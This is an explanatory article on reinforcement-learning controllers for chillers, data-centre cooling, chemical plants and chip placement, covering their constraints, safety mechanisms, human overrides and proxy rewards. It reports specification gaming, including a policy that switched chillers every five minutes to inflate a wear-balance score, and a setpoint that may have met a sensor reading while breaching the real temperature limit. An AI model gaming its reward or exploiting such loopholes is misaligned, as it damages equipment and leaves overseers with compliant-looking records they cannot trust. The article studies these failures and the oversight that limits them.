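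Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied the whole list, and control passed back to Trane's rules. The published account includes no example of such a conflict, so this one is invented. One manager requires two pumps whenever two chillers run. Another caps the flow below what two pumps deliver at their lowest speed. Each rule is reasonable, but together they forbid running two chillers. The developers had to trace each conflict and ask which rules the plant really needed.

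Other limits left some actions available but excluded good ones. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's controller, and several times found that Trane's controller had taken an action BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those limits.

Trane's controller also broke some of the outcome constraints during the trial. In one of the two experiments, BCOOLER satisfied them most of the time and about as often as Trane's controller did. Luo and colleagues conclude that some constraints had been set too tight. But Trane's controller could also have broken a constraint by running the plant badly, so someone who knows the plant has to judge whether each one was too tight.

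All the faulty limits that Luo and colleagues describe were too strict, and they report no missing ones. Overly strict limits are easier to find because they leave the software with no allowed action or make it behave visibly differently from the old controller. A missing limit shows up only if the policy happens to do something harmful and a person recognizes the harm. Nobody reported a missing limit in two three-month experiments, which is mildly reassuring, but the list could still have lacked limits on harmful actions that the policy never took.

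Some faults were in the data. The developers found sensors that used different units from the limits. If a sensor reports in Celsius and the limit of 45 was meant in Fahrenheit, the limit permits water at 113°F. Other sensors were stuck on one value or gave physically impossible readings. The team made a checklist from the problems at the first site, and work at the second site went much faster.

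### Putting the limits in the reward instead

Several of BCOOLER's developers also tried to express wear on the chillers as part of a reward. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulated plant with two chillers. They wanted one chiller to run at a time and the two to swap every few hours, so that both would wear equally. The reward included a balance score:

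$$h = -\frac{1}{\log 2}\,(p_1 \log p_1 + p_2 \log p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two chillers' shares of the total running time. The score is 0 if only one chiller has run and 1 if the shares are equal.

One standard algorithm learned to switch the chillers every five minutes, which quickly brings their shares of running time close to equal. In a real plant, switching that fast damages the machines. This policy still earned a slightly higher total reward than a two-level policy that ran each chiller for hours and used 10 percent less energy. This is a clear case of specification gaming, with equal running time as the proxy for low wear. The researchers had also tried penalizing frequent switching, but those penalties made it hard to learn a useful policy. BCOOLER's two-hour rule prevents the problem, but people have to write the rule.

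Designers can also rank the limits inside the reward. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) did this for an Australian university's plant in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*. Their reward penalized the policy only for the highest-ranked limit it was breaking, and counted energy use only once the policy met the top-ranked limits. Over a two-month evaluation period, the policy used 28 percent less energy than the existing rules. The paper describes no live deployment. The minimum chiller load was not among the top-ranked limits, and the policy ran chillers below it more often than the existing rules did, mainly when the buildings needed very little cooling.

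Penalties have worked in a live plant, however. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the air-cooling units in a commercial data centre. For a temperature $T$ and a threshold $\rho$, their penalty was proportional to

$$\ln(1 + e^{T - \rho})$$

The penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above it, so training steers the policy away before it reaches the limit. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the team measured energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in the cooling system and no breach of a safety or operating limit. The penalties covered two temperatures, that of the air reaching the servers and that of the air leaving the cooling units. Finding workable weights for two kinds of limit is probably much easier than for 24.

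There is little evidence comparing the approaches directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites one study in which software corrected unsafe actions after the policy had chosen them. Combined with initial training by imitation, these corrections reduced temperature violations far more than penalties in the reward did.

### The chiller set to 47°F

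BCOOLER once set a chiller to 47°F, although the limit on the supply water was 45°F. The setting was allowed because the limit applied to a sensor on the main supply pipe, while the chiller used its own internal sensor to reach its setpoint. The two sensors measured water at nearby points and should have roughly agreed, but the chiller's read 2°F higher. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply sensor read 43°F, and cooling the water more than necessary wasted electricity. At 47°F, the supply sensor read exactly 45°F.

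Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered, describing it as a correction for a badly calibrated sensor. They don't say which sensor was wrong, so it's unclear whether this was an improvement.

| Faulty sensor | Real supply temperature with the chiller at 45°F | Real supply temperature with the chiller at 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller's sensor reads 2°F too high | 43°F | 45°F |
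| Supply sensor reads 2°F too low | 45°F | 47°F |
| Each is off by 1°F | 44°F | 46°F |

In the top row, BCOOLER removed waste that had remained under the old rules. In the other two, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, but every record showed that the plant had complied. The policy would behave identically in all three cases because the readings were its only information. It found settings that kept one particular reading at or below 45, which is what its training rewarded.

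In a discussion of specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) noted that the ingenuity an agent uses to find new ways to achieve an objective becomes a problem when the agent exploits a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome. Here even the engineers had to check the sensors to tell whether the optimizer had found a new solution or a loophole.

Some evidence supports the favourable interpretation. Luo and colleagues show data from a plant where the readings from the chillers' sensors jumped after someone recalibrated them. This suggests that the chillers' sensors had been the faulty ones there, though it doesn't establish that the same was true in the 47°F case. The managers may also have chosen 45°F because the building had been comfortable whenever the supply sensor showed that number. In that case the limit applied to the sensor's reading rather than the true temperature, and a constant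 error would do no harm, but drift after the managers chose the limit would still be a problem.

Optimization makes such errors matter more. A controller that keeps the supply reading at 43°F is two degrees below the limit, so a supply sensor that reads one degree too low causes no breach. A controller that has learned to run at exactly 45°F has no margin, so any error in the same direction puts the water over the limit. An action constraint capping the chiller's own setpoint at 45°F would have kept the margin but given up the saving. A cheaper remedy is to measure the water with a separate, accurate thermometer whenever two sensors that should agree give different readings.

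### Savings of 9 and 13 percent

The first plant cooled several university buildings, and the second served a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran on alternate days for three months, so that both operated under similar weather and weekly routines. The developers left out the two hours after each changeover, when the previous controller's actions could still affect the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each group.

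BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's own rules at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial building. Luo and colleagues report no margin of error for either figure. Trane's engineers had tuned those rules while preparing the sites, so the savings over an untuned plant could be larger.

Other features of the trial, however, suggest that savings over a whole year could be smaller. The trial took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load low. On hot, busy days, a plant uses the most electricity, but its machines run close to full capacity, which leaves fewer choices to improve. The developers' chart of savings by weather and load also suggests that they averaged percentages. If they did, weighting by time would give a quiet hour as much influence as a busy one.

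Savings grew during the experiment. The developers suggest this was because BCOOLER had more data to learn from, they fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. They could not separate these causes because testing each change would have required running two versions side by side for longer than the experiments lasted. The 9 and 13 percent savings therefore reflect both BCOOLER and the team's continuing adjustments to its limits, data and code. Luo and colleagues report that occupants stayed equally comfortable, but they base this on the plant's compliance with the managers' limits and mention no survey of the occupants.

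Trane has continued to work on learned control in a somewhat different form. In August 2026 Trane Technologies announced a controller from its AI laboratory that uses a learned model of a building to compare thousands of possible strategies. In early tests it cut energy use by up to 19 percent, and field trials are next. Someone still has to write each building's limits on comfort and on how often equipment switches.

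### Three hours of random settings on a server floor

BCOOLER explored only among actions that its networks predicted to be safe, but a controller that hasn't learned anything yet has no such predictions. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that started without any, on a server floor in a large Google data centre. It controlled the fan speed and water valve of each of many dozens of air-handling units, which blow cooled air towards the servers.

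For about three hours, the software changed every fan and valve at random. Each setting started from its previous value and moved by a random amount every 30 seconds:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \text{ drawn evenly from } [-\Delta, \Delta]$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and $\Delta$ limited each step to protect the equipment from sudden changes. Both are action constraints, and the formula has no temperature term.

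A range that is safe for each unit separately isn't necessarily safe for all of them together. The old controllers may have run each fan at its minimum at some point, but never all of them at once. If the settings of dozens of units change independently and at random, that combination is very unlikely but still possible. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) asked whether the step limit was the only safeguard or whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published paper describes the range and step limits but doesn't mention such monitoring.

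After the three hours, the team fitted a simple linear model of how each setting affected nearby temperatures and air pressures. Every 30 seconds, the controller used the model to plan a sequence of settings, applied only the first and then planned again. It treated the temperature and pressure targets as weighted penalties and the ranges and step sizes as hard limits. It used the median of each local group of sensors so that one failed sensor would not distort its input. A median would help little with BCOOLER's two disagreeing sensors, since the median of two readings is their average.

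To test the value of random exploration, the team built the same kind of model from three datasets and let each model control the floor's cooling for about a day. The costs below combine fan power and water use, in arbitrary units, for periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Data used to build the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random settings | 110.2 |
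| 1 week of the old controllers' records | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of settings that each looked best at the time | 140.4 |

The week of records held 56 times as much data as the three random hours, but the controller trained on it performed worse and strayed further from its targets. As in Trane's records, the recorded settings had varied too little for the model to learn much.

Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9 percent. The saving came partly from coordinating the units, which had worked independently, and partly from running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures. The old controllers were still cheaper when the incoming water was cold and the servers were not busy. The team compared days of the new controller with a single week of the old ones, and said that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

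## Who supervises an autonomous plant controller, and how can they stop it?

In 2016, Google's data centre operators received recommendations from a learned system and adjusted the cooling themselves. By 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling directly, while the operators set its limits, watched it and could switch it off. BCOOLER builds on that work.

### Recommendations that people carried out

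The 2016 system consisted of neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors (Evans and Gao, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, 2016). Some predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computers. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommending changes that would break an operating limit. Operators then decided whether to make each recommended change.

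Jim Gao, the Google engineer who proposed the project, described an early test in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Gao had helped design the cooling equipment, and when he and the operators of a data centre in Iowa looked at the system's recommendations, they thought it had learned the wrong thing. They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell sharply.

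In this case, expert review was a poor way to judge whether an action would save energy. A recommendation that went against the operators' habits looked like a mistake to them, even when it wasn't one. They could try it at fairly low risk because, by Gao's account, it respected the limits they already used, such as how quickly a chiller may turn on and off. The energy readings then showed whether it saved energy, but they would not have revealed slow damage, such as wear on a pump.

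The story describes one success, and Gao told it years later. He doesn't mention how often operators rejected a recommendation, or whether they were ever right to. He is now chief executive of Phaidra, which sells reinforcement learning controllers for industrial plants, so he has a commercial interest in such stories.

### From approving actions to setting limits

The operators told Google that the recommendations had taught them better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, as Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Gao recalls that operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes. The new system acted every five minutes. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator quoted by VentureBeat, said that automation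 allowed finer and more frequent adjustments, with fewer mistakes.

Having a person approve each decision is still practical where decisions are rare. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes a trial at a Japanese craft brewery, where a reinforcement learning program planned the temperatures for a whole fermentation. The brewmaster had only this one plan to review and approve, then set the temperatures by hand and checked the beer's quality along the way. Fermentation took 10 days instead of 14.

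At Google, people no longer reviewed each action before it took effect. When operators set limits instead of approving each action, they have to think of every rule beforehand and can't rely on spotting an action that breaks an unwritten one. The managers at BCOOLER's sites found this much harder. Google kept the 2018 system within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range later.

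Operators could still watch Google's autonomous cooling system, see its confidence in planned changes, and intervene. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Joe Kava, Google's vice president of data centres, says managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more to AI. But people had screened the earlier system's recommendations, so its record was weaker evidence of how a system would behave when acting alone.

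### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. This table groups them by the problem they deal with.

| Problem | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prediction | Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Forbidden action | Two-layer verification | Checks each action against limits in the cloud, then again at the data centre |
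| Lost connection | Constant communication between cloud and plant | Lets each side notice if the other stops responding |
| Violation in progress | Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits while the AI is in control |
| Violation in progress | Automatic failover | Moves the plant to a "neutral state" after a violation |
| Human objection | Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, and puts their commands above the AI's |
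| Any handover | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes in the plant |
| Any handover | Backup rules | Run the plant with ordinary automation once the AI is off |

Uncertainty estimation works before the controller acts, but it depends on the software detecting when its own predictions are poor. Like BCOOLER's networks, that software can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Monitoring and failover don't depend on accurate predictions. However, they respond only after the plant has crossed a limit, so they can shorten a violation but not prevent it.

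A lost connection is dangerous because conditions keep changing, so the last settings the plant received on a cool morning might be wrong by the afternoon. Gamble and Gao don't say how long the plant would wait before returning to its own rules, or what the neutral state involves.

Operators can use the override because the backup rules take over immediately when the AI is switched off. The servers are still producing heat, so something has to keep controlling the cooling.

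### Why the data centre checks again

The second check matters most when the cloud software is at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outdated file in the cloud allows chilled water up to 60°F, while the data centre's own limit is 52°F. The cloud software would approve a setting of 58°F, but the local control system at the data centre would reject it. This check could also stop a forbidden instruction that an intruder sent or that a fault corrupted on the way.

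Gao remembers a colleague submitting a code change from a laptop in a 90-megawatt data centre, and a chiller the size of a bus starting up beside them. They were delighted, because they had not known whether anyone could control such equipment from the cloud. But a mistake in the code could also have started the chiller.

The local check gives little protection if nobody thought of a limit, since that limit would probably be missing from both lists. It also can't stop a setting that is within every limit but wrong for the conditions. At BCOOLER's sites, the building management system (the software that runs the building's equipment) similarly checked each action and could modify it before passing it on.

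### Savings of 40, 12 and 30 percent

In the 2016 pilot, Google switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and measured 40 percent less energy use for cooling when they were on. Energy used for anything other than computing fell by 15 percent, which would have lowered a PUE (total energy divided by computing energy) of 1.20 to 1.17.

In 2018 Google used a different measure, the electric power needed per ton of cooling, and compared it with a baseline from before AI control. The improvement was 12 percent when autonomous control began and about 30 percent nine months later.

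The difference between 40 and 30 percent doesn't show what Google lost by giving up human approval, because the two figures are based on different measures and baselines and the 2018 system had narrower limits. It is also unclear whether the 2018 baseline includes the period when operators were already following the AI's recommendations. If it does, the baseline includes part of the AI's benefit, and the 30 percent figure understates the total.

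Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12 to 30 percent to the system learning from more data. Weather may also have contributed, since the nine months cover several seasons and they don't say whether the baseline accounts for the seasons. Fuenffinger was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. BCOOLER also saved more in cool weather.

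These are savings on cooling alone. Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data centre energy, estimated that cooling used around 10 percent of a data centre's energy in 2018. On that estimate, cutting cooling energy by 30 percent saves about 3 percent of the total.

### BCOOLER's switch

BCOOLER could not take over a building by itself. Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and Luo and colleagues explain that BCOOLER's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to accept them. Control then returned to Trane's rules if any of the following happened:

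- BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.
- It produced no action, because of a software fault or because its constraints conflicted.
- DeepMind or Trane was uncomfortable with its recommendations and disabled it.

Either Trane or DeepMind, which developed BCOOLER, could disable the controller, but it could not resume until Trane flipped the switch again. This division is sensible because a controller's developers are likely to be the most eager to keep it running.

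The automatic returns also helped reveal faults. The developers found some problems with the sensor data only by monitoring BCOOLER closely or noticing that the building had "kicked out" the controller.

The automatic check for broken constraints relied on the plant's sensors. When the chiller was set to 47°F, the check would not have reacted if the supply sensor was the faulty one, because that sensor showed a permitted temperature. Someone would have had to suspect the reading and use the manual switch. Stopping BCOOLER also didn't immediately undo its effects on the plant.

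### Operators who asked whether they could stop the AI

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its operators must keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level while using as little steam as possible. The plant's automatic controls could not do this well, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement learning policy in a simulator to take over the task.

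As at Google, people carried out the policy's decisions at first. Operators typed its valve settings into the plant's control system, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which is based partly on interviews with plant staff. In early 2022 the policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days. After a maintenance shutdown it ran for most of another year, and ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it, as Yokogawa (2023) announced. The companies report that the policy used 40 percent less steam than manual control and that "no problems were observed".

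In interviews about the 35-day test, staff said that operators had phoned a colleague several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant had safety instrumentation, and staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. The calls suggest that the operators on shift knew how to stop it but were unsure whether they were allowed to. Yokogawa doesn't report what the colleague told them. In an emergency, operators who waited for permission could stop the AI too late.

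Google's data centres had a set of automatic rules to fall back on if the AI was stopped. At Yokkaichi, no automatic controller had managed the two valves well, so without the policy the operators would presumably have to adjust them by hand again. They need to keep that skill, even though the policy now does the work that gave them practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a similar concern about data centre staff.

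The Yokkaichi staff have learned some new ways to operate the valves by watching the policy. They have also become comfortable leaving it in control, and one of them rated its reliability at 100 percent, although that remark appears on a page promoting Yokogawa's product. Such confidence can make people watch less closely.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several cooperating policies were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers trained the policies in a simulator, tested their reliability and introduced them in three phases. The engineers connected them to Yokogawa's production control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less power. A detailed evaluation was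 still under way.

The announcement also lists a significant decrease in manual intervention as a benefit. The companies report that the process was more stable, which may be why operators intervened less. But operators would also intervene less if they were paying less attention.

### Data centre cooling in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Meta began a pilot in which a policy directly controlled how much air the fans supplied to a data centre. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator because learning on the live system could have overheated the servers. The simulator also let engineers train the policy on conditions missing from the records. Fan energy fell by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent, and temperatures stayed within specifications.

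Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but the savings it quotes come from the pilot. The policy sets only the airflow, but too little air could overheat the servers. Neither account explains who monitors the policy, when it hands back control or how an operator can override it. Meta may have all of these safeguards, but outsiders can't compare them with Google's.

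Phaidra also controls customers' data centres autonomously. Gao says its software sends settings to the customer's existing control system, which carries them out, and that his team puts a lot of work into defining guardrails. He thinks fixed rules are fine for about 90 percent of a facility's control tasks, such as how fast a valve opens, and wants AI only for decisions that affect the whole plant.

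Such systems remain unusual. Zhan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that most data centres still used conventional controllers, which operators tuned by hand and ran cautiously to prevent overheating. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a trial due to start in July 2026. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes a pilot at an NVIDIA campus of AI agents that can coordinate a building's systems, which Honeywell introduced in October 2026. Neither report says whether the system uses reinforcement learning.

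Many operators don't want to hand over control. In the annual survey by the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centre reliability, only 31 percent of respondents trusted AI to control equipment settings, Denise Dubie reported. The figure was 35 percent a year earlier, according to GIXtools' *Data center survey*. The share who expected AI to reduce human error fell by 11 percentage points to 40 percent. The survey asked about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots rather than cooling controllers.

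One proposal for winning operators' trust is to have the controller explain its actions. For *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's liquid cooling system. They trained a reinforcement learning policy in it, then trained a language model to imitate the policy and explain each action in ordinary language. The language model controlled the simulated plant better than the original policy did.

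Cooling experts judged whether each explanation matched the action and covered all of it. This check is useful to an operator who has to decide quickly whether to intervene. But an explanation can fit an action well without being the reason the model chose it, and the check could not show whether it was.

Naug and colleagues also recommend running a controller in "shadow mode" before it goes into production. The controller receives live readings and chooses settings, but the plant doesn't apply them. Operators can look for strange or forbidden choices without risking the equipment. But they can't see what those choices would have done to the plant, so shadow mode would not have settled the disagreement in Iowa.

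### Reported incidents

There seems to be no public report of an accident, outage or damaged machine caused by a reinforcement learning controller in a cooling or chemical plant. This is only weak evidence that the controllers are safe, because few plants use them and nearly all the accounts come from companies that built or bought them. Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) describes a yearly study of the causes of data centre outages, but an operator might record a controller's mistake simply as a cooling failure.

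The published accounts of the Google, Trane, Yokogawa and Meta systems also don't report how many times an operator used the override or an automatic check returned control to the old system. Those numbers, with the reason for each case, would reveal near misses.

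## Does the score used to train a chip placer predict a good chip?

In most tests so far, the score Google used to train its chip placer, later named AlphaChip, has predicted the length of the finished chip's wiring moderately well and its timing poorly. The score is a quick estimate of a layout's quality. Google used an estimate because fully evaluating one layout can take three days, and a reinforcement learning policy needs tens of thousands of layouts to learn from.

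### Why the large components come first

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and lay out each one separately. A block in Google's AI chips contains up to a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. Floorplanning means choosing where the macros go. Design software then fits the standard cells around them, builds the network that carries the clock signal and routes the wires.

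Engineers judge the result by its power use, area and timing. A signal has to reach its destination before a deadline set by the chip's clock, and engineers call any lateness negative slack. They check both the latest signal's lateness (worst negative slack) and the combined lateness of all late signals (total negative slack).

These measurements depend on the wires, which don't exist yet when the macros are placed. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced Google's method, reports that engineers waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate one layout. They repeated this for months, revising the layout each time.

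### How AlphaChip places a block

AlphaChip lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. It then works through these steps:

1. The policy places one macro at a time in a grid cell, starting with the largest.
2. A simpler program places the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together and pushes overlapping clusters apart.
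3. The software scores the layout and gives the policy its only reward.

The reward is the negative of a *proxy cost*:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + \gamma \times \text{density} + \lambda \times \text{congestion}$$

To estimate wirelength, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the points a connection must join and adds its width and height. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. The real wire may be longer because it has to go around obstacles. Density measures how full the fullest grid cells are. Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space the connections would use in the most crowded cells.

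Some requirements limit the policy's choices directly, and others affect only its score.

| Requirement | How training deals with it |
|---|---|
| Macros must not overlap | Software forbids the grid cell |
| Some areas are reserved, for example for clock wiring | Software forbids the grid cell |
| No grid cell may be more than 60 percent full | Software forbids the grid cell; lower density also improves the score |
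| Wires must fit in the available space | Penalty for estimated congestion |
| Signals must arrive on time | Neither limited nor scored |
| Power use should be low | Neither limited nor scored |

Forbidding cells doesn't guarantee a complete layout, because early macros can leave no permitted space for a later one. Placing the largest macros first makes this less likely.

A finished chip must meet firm limits on congestion and timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that a layout will fail later if congestion exceeds 1 percent or if the latest signal is much more than 150 picoseconds late. The training software can't check either limit quickly, so it replaces the congestion limit with a penalty and leaves out timing. Google expected short wiring to help with timing and power.

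### Changing the weights can reverse the ranking

The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01. In the code that Google released in 2022, the density weight is 1.0 and the congestion weight is 0.5. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by a group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), reports this mismatch and adds that Google engineers recommended 0.5 for each.

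Suppose the policy has produced two layouts, A with shorter wiring and B with less crowding. The numbers are invented but close to real scores.

| | Layout A | Layout B | Better layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| Density | 0.50 | 0.45 | B |
| Congestion | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |
| Cost with both weights at 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.1315 | A |
| Cost with density at 1.0 and congestion at 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.92 | B |
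| Cost with both weights at 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.695 | B |

With the paper's weights, wirelength makes up 88 percent of layout A's cost, so the policy would learn to shorten wires almost regardless of crowding. With the released code's weights, wirelength makes up less than 10 percent. If the two weights are equal, the ranking changes at 0.08. (The paper and the code may also scale the three terms differently, in which case their weights would not be directly comparable.)

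Real layouts don't always show this trade-off. The UCSD group trained AlphaChip with different weights on two academic test circuits. On one, lowering both weights from 0.5 to 0.01 shortened the estimated wiring by 3 percent and raised congestion by 15 percent. On the other, it shortened the wiring by 10 percent and slightly reduced congestion.

Google tested the congestion weight on one of its own blocks, using commercial software to evaluate the layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues call 0.1 the "sweet spot" for that block because it kept congestion low without adding much wire, which also helped timing. It is ten times the weight they report for their main experiments. A different block could need a different weight, much as YouTube's videos needed different trade-offs between quality and bitrate.

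### How the proxy compares with the finished design

The UCSD group measured the proxy's accuracy on Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros. They took 15 layouts produced by AlphaChip's code, ran each through the full design process in commercial software, and compared the proxy cost with the final measurements. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the test with 30 layouts and a more modern manufacturing technology in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025).

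The comparison used the Kendall rank correlation, which is based on how often the proxy and the final measurement put a pair of layouts in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on only half.

| Final measurement | 15 layouts, 45-nanometre technology | 30 layouts, 7-nanometre technology |
|---|---|---|
| Length of wiring | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Worst lateness | 0.20 | 0.05 |
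| Total lateness | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the larger test, the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wiring in about 70 percent of pairs and a smaller worst lateness in about 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The first column covers only 15 layouts, so chance could easily explain every figure in it.

Both tests included only layouts that already scored well, so they can't show whether the proxy separates good layouts from terrible ones, though it may do that well. The tests are more relevant to the later part of training, when the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes. At that stage, a lower proxy cost probably still means less wire, but it may not mean better timing.

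Other figures in the updated paper are more favourable to the proxy. Cheng and colleagues list the final layouts from nine training runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane to show how much results vary. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the layout with the better proxy score also had less total lateness, a correlation of 0.72. Nine layouts of one circuit are too few to outweigh the larger test, but they make it harder to dismiss the proxy altogether.

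The proxy did much worse at comparing layouts from different methods. For BlackParrot, a larger processor, the group compared six layouts in 45-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, produced the layout with the best proxy cost (0.878) but the worst total lateness (3,013 nanoseconds). A human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost (1.263) but the best total lateness (322 nanoseconds). In two newer technologies, the expert's BlackParrot layout again had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's but better timing.

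Mirhoseini and colleagues give no correlation figures, but they evaluated finished macro placements for five blocks of Google's AI chips with commercial software. All five met the congestion and timing requirements, although timing was not part of the reward. This is good evidence that a policy trained on the proxy score can produce usable layouts, but weaker evidence that a better proxy score means better timing. In three blocks, AlphaChip's layout used less wire than the engineers' own, but in two of those three the total lateness of its signals was greater. Google took these measurements before building the clock network or finishing the wiring, so they were partly estimates.

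### Less wire, later signals

A layout with less total wirelength can make a slower chip, because the slowest connections limit a chip's speed. Suppose a new layout takes one unit off each of 100 connections that were already fast enough and adds ten units to the slowest one. Total wirelength falls by 90 units, but the chip gets slower.

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found this mismatch in several placers. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits and uses the open-source software OpenROAD to take each layout through the full process. Eight of the circuits contain macros. The table shows average results for four of the six macro placers tested, relative to OpenROAD's own placer. Lower is better, and 1.00 means the result equals that of OpenROAD's placer.

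| Placer | Estimated wiring between macros | Final wiring | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA (evolutionary search) | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer (reinforcement learning) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP (mathematical optimization) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| MaskPlace (reinforcement learning) | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

Of the four placers, MaskPlace had by far the worst estimated wiring but the best timing. AutoDMP was the only one to shorten the final wiring, but its signals arrived the latest.

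Wang and colleagues traced AutoDMP's timing problems on a version of Ariane to buffers, small amplifiers that design software inserts to speed up signals on long wires. The software inserted fewer in AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left more signals late. AutoDMP's slowest path had shorter wires than ChiPFormer's, but the signal took longer to travel it.

Part of ChiPBench's result probably doesn't apply to AlphaChip, which it did not test. Several of the placers it tested estimated only the wiring between macros, and this predicted the final wirelength poorly. An estimate that included the standard cells predicted it very well. AlphaChip places clusters of standard cells before scoring, so its estimate should be closer to the one that included them. But even the final wirelength was only weakly related to timing, and that problem does apply to AlphaChip. Wang and colleagues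 also acknowledge that their collection of circuits is small and that OpenROAD has limited capabilities.

### Scoring layouts at a later stage

A designer could avoid the proxy by scoring each layout later in the process. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) measured what this would require. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits by changing one placer's settings, and ranked them by worst lateness at several stages. They used a different rank correlation, Spearman's, which is also 1 when two rankings agree completely.

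| When the layout gets its score | Correlation with final worst lateness | Average hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| After placement, by wirelength | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
| After placement, by estimated timing | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| After building the clock network | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| After planning the wires' approximate routes | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| After finishing the wires | 1 by definition | 3.7 |

Timing estimates made before the clock network exists were almost as uninformative as wirelength. Planning the approximate routes made the largest difference and took about 12 minutes per layout, which is still slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and Han needed about 63 hours to make and score 5,000 layouts with 16 processes running at once. At that rate, 20,000 layouts would take more than ten days. The largest of their ten circuits had 427,000 standard cells, while Google's blocks have millions.

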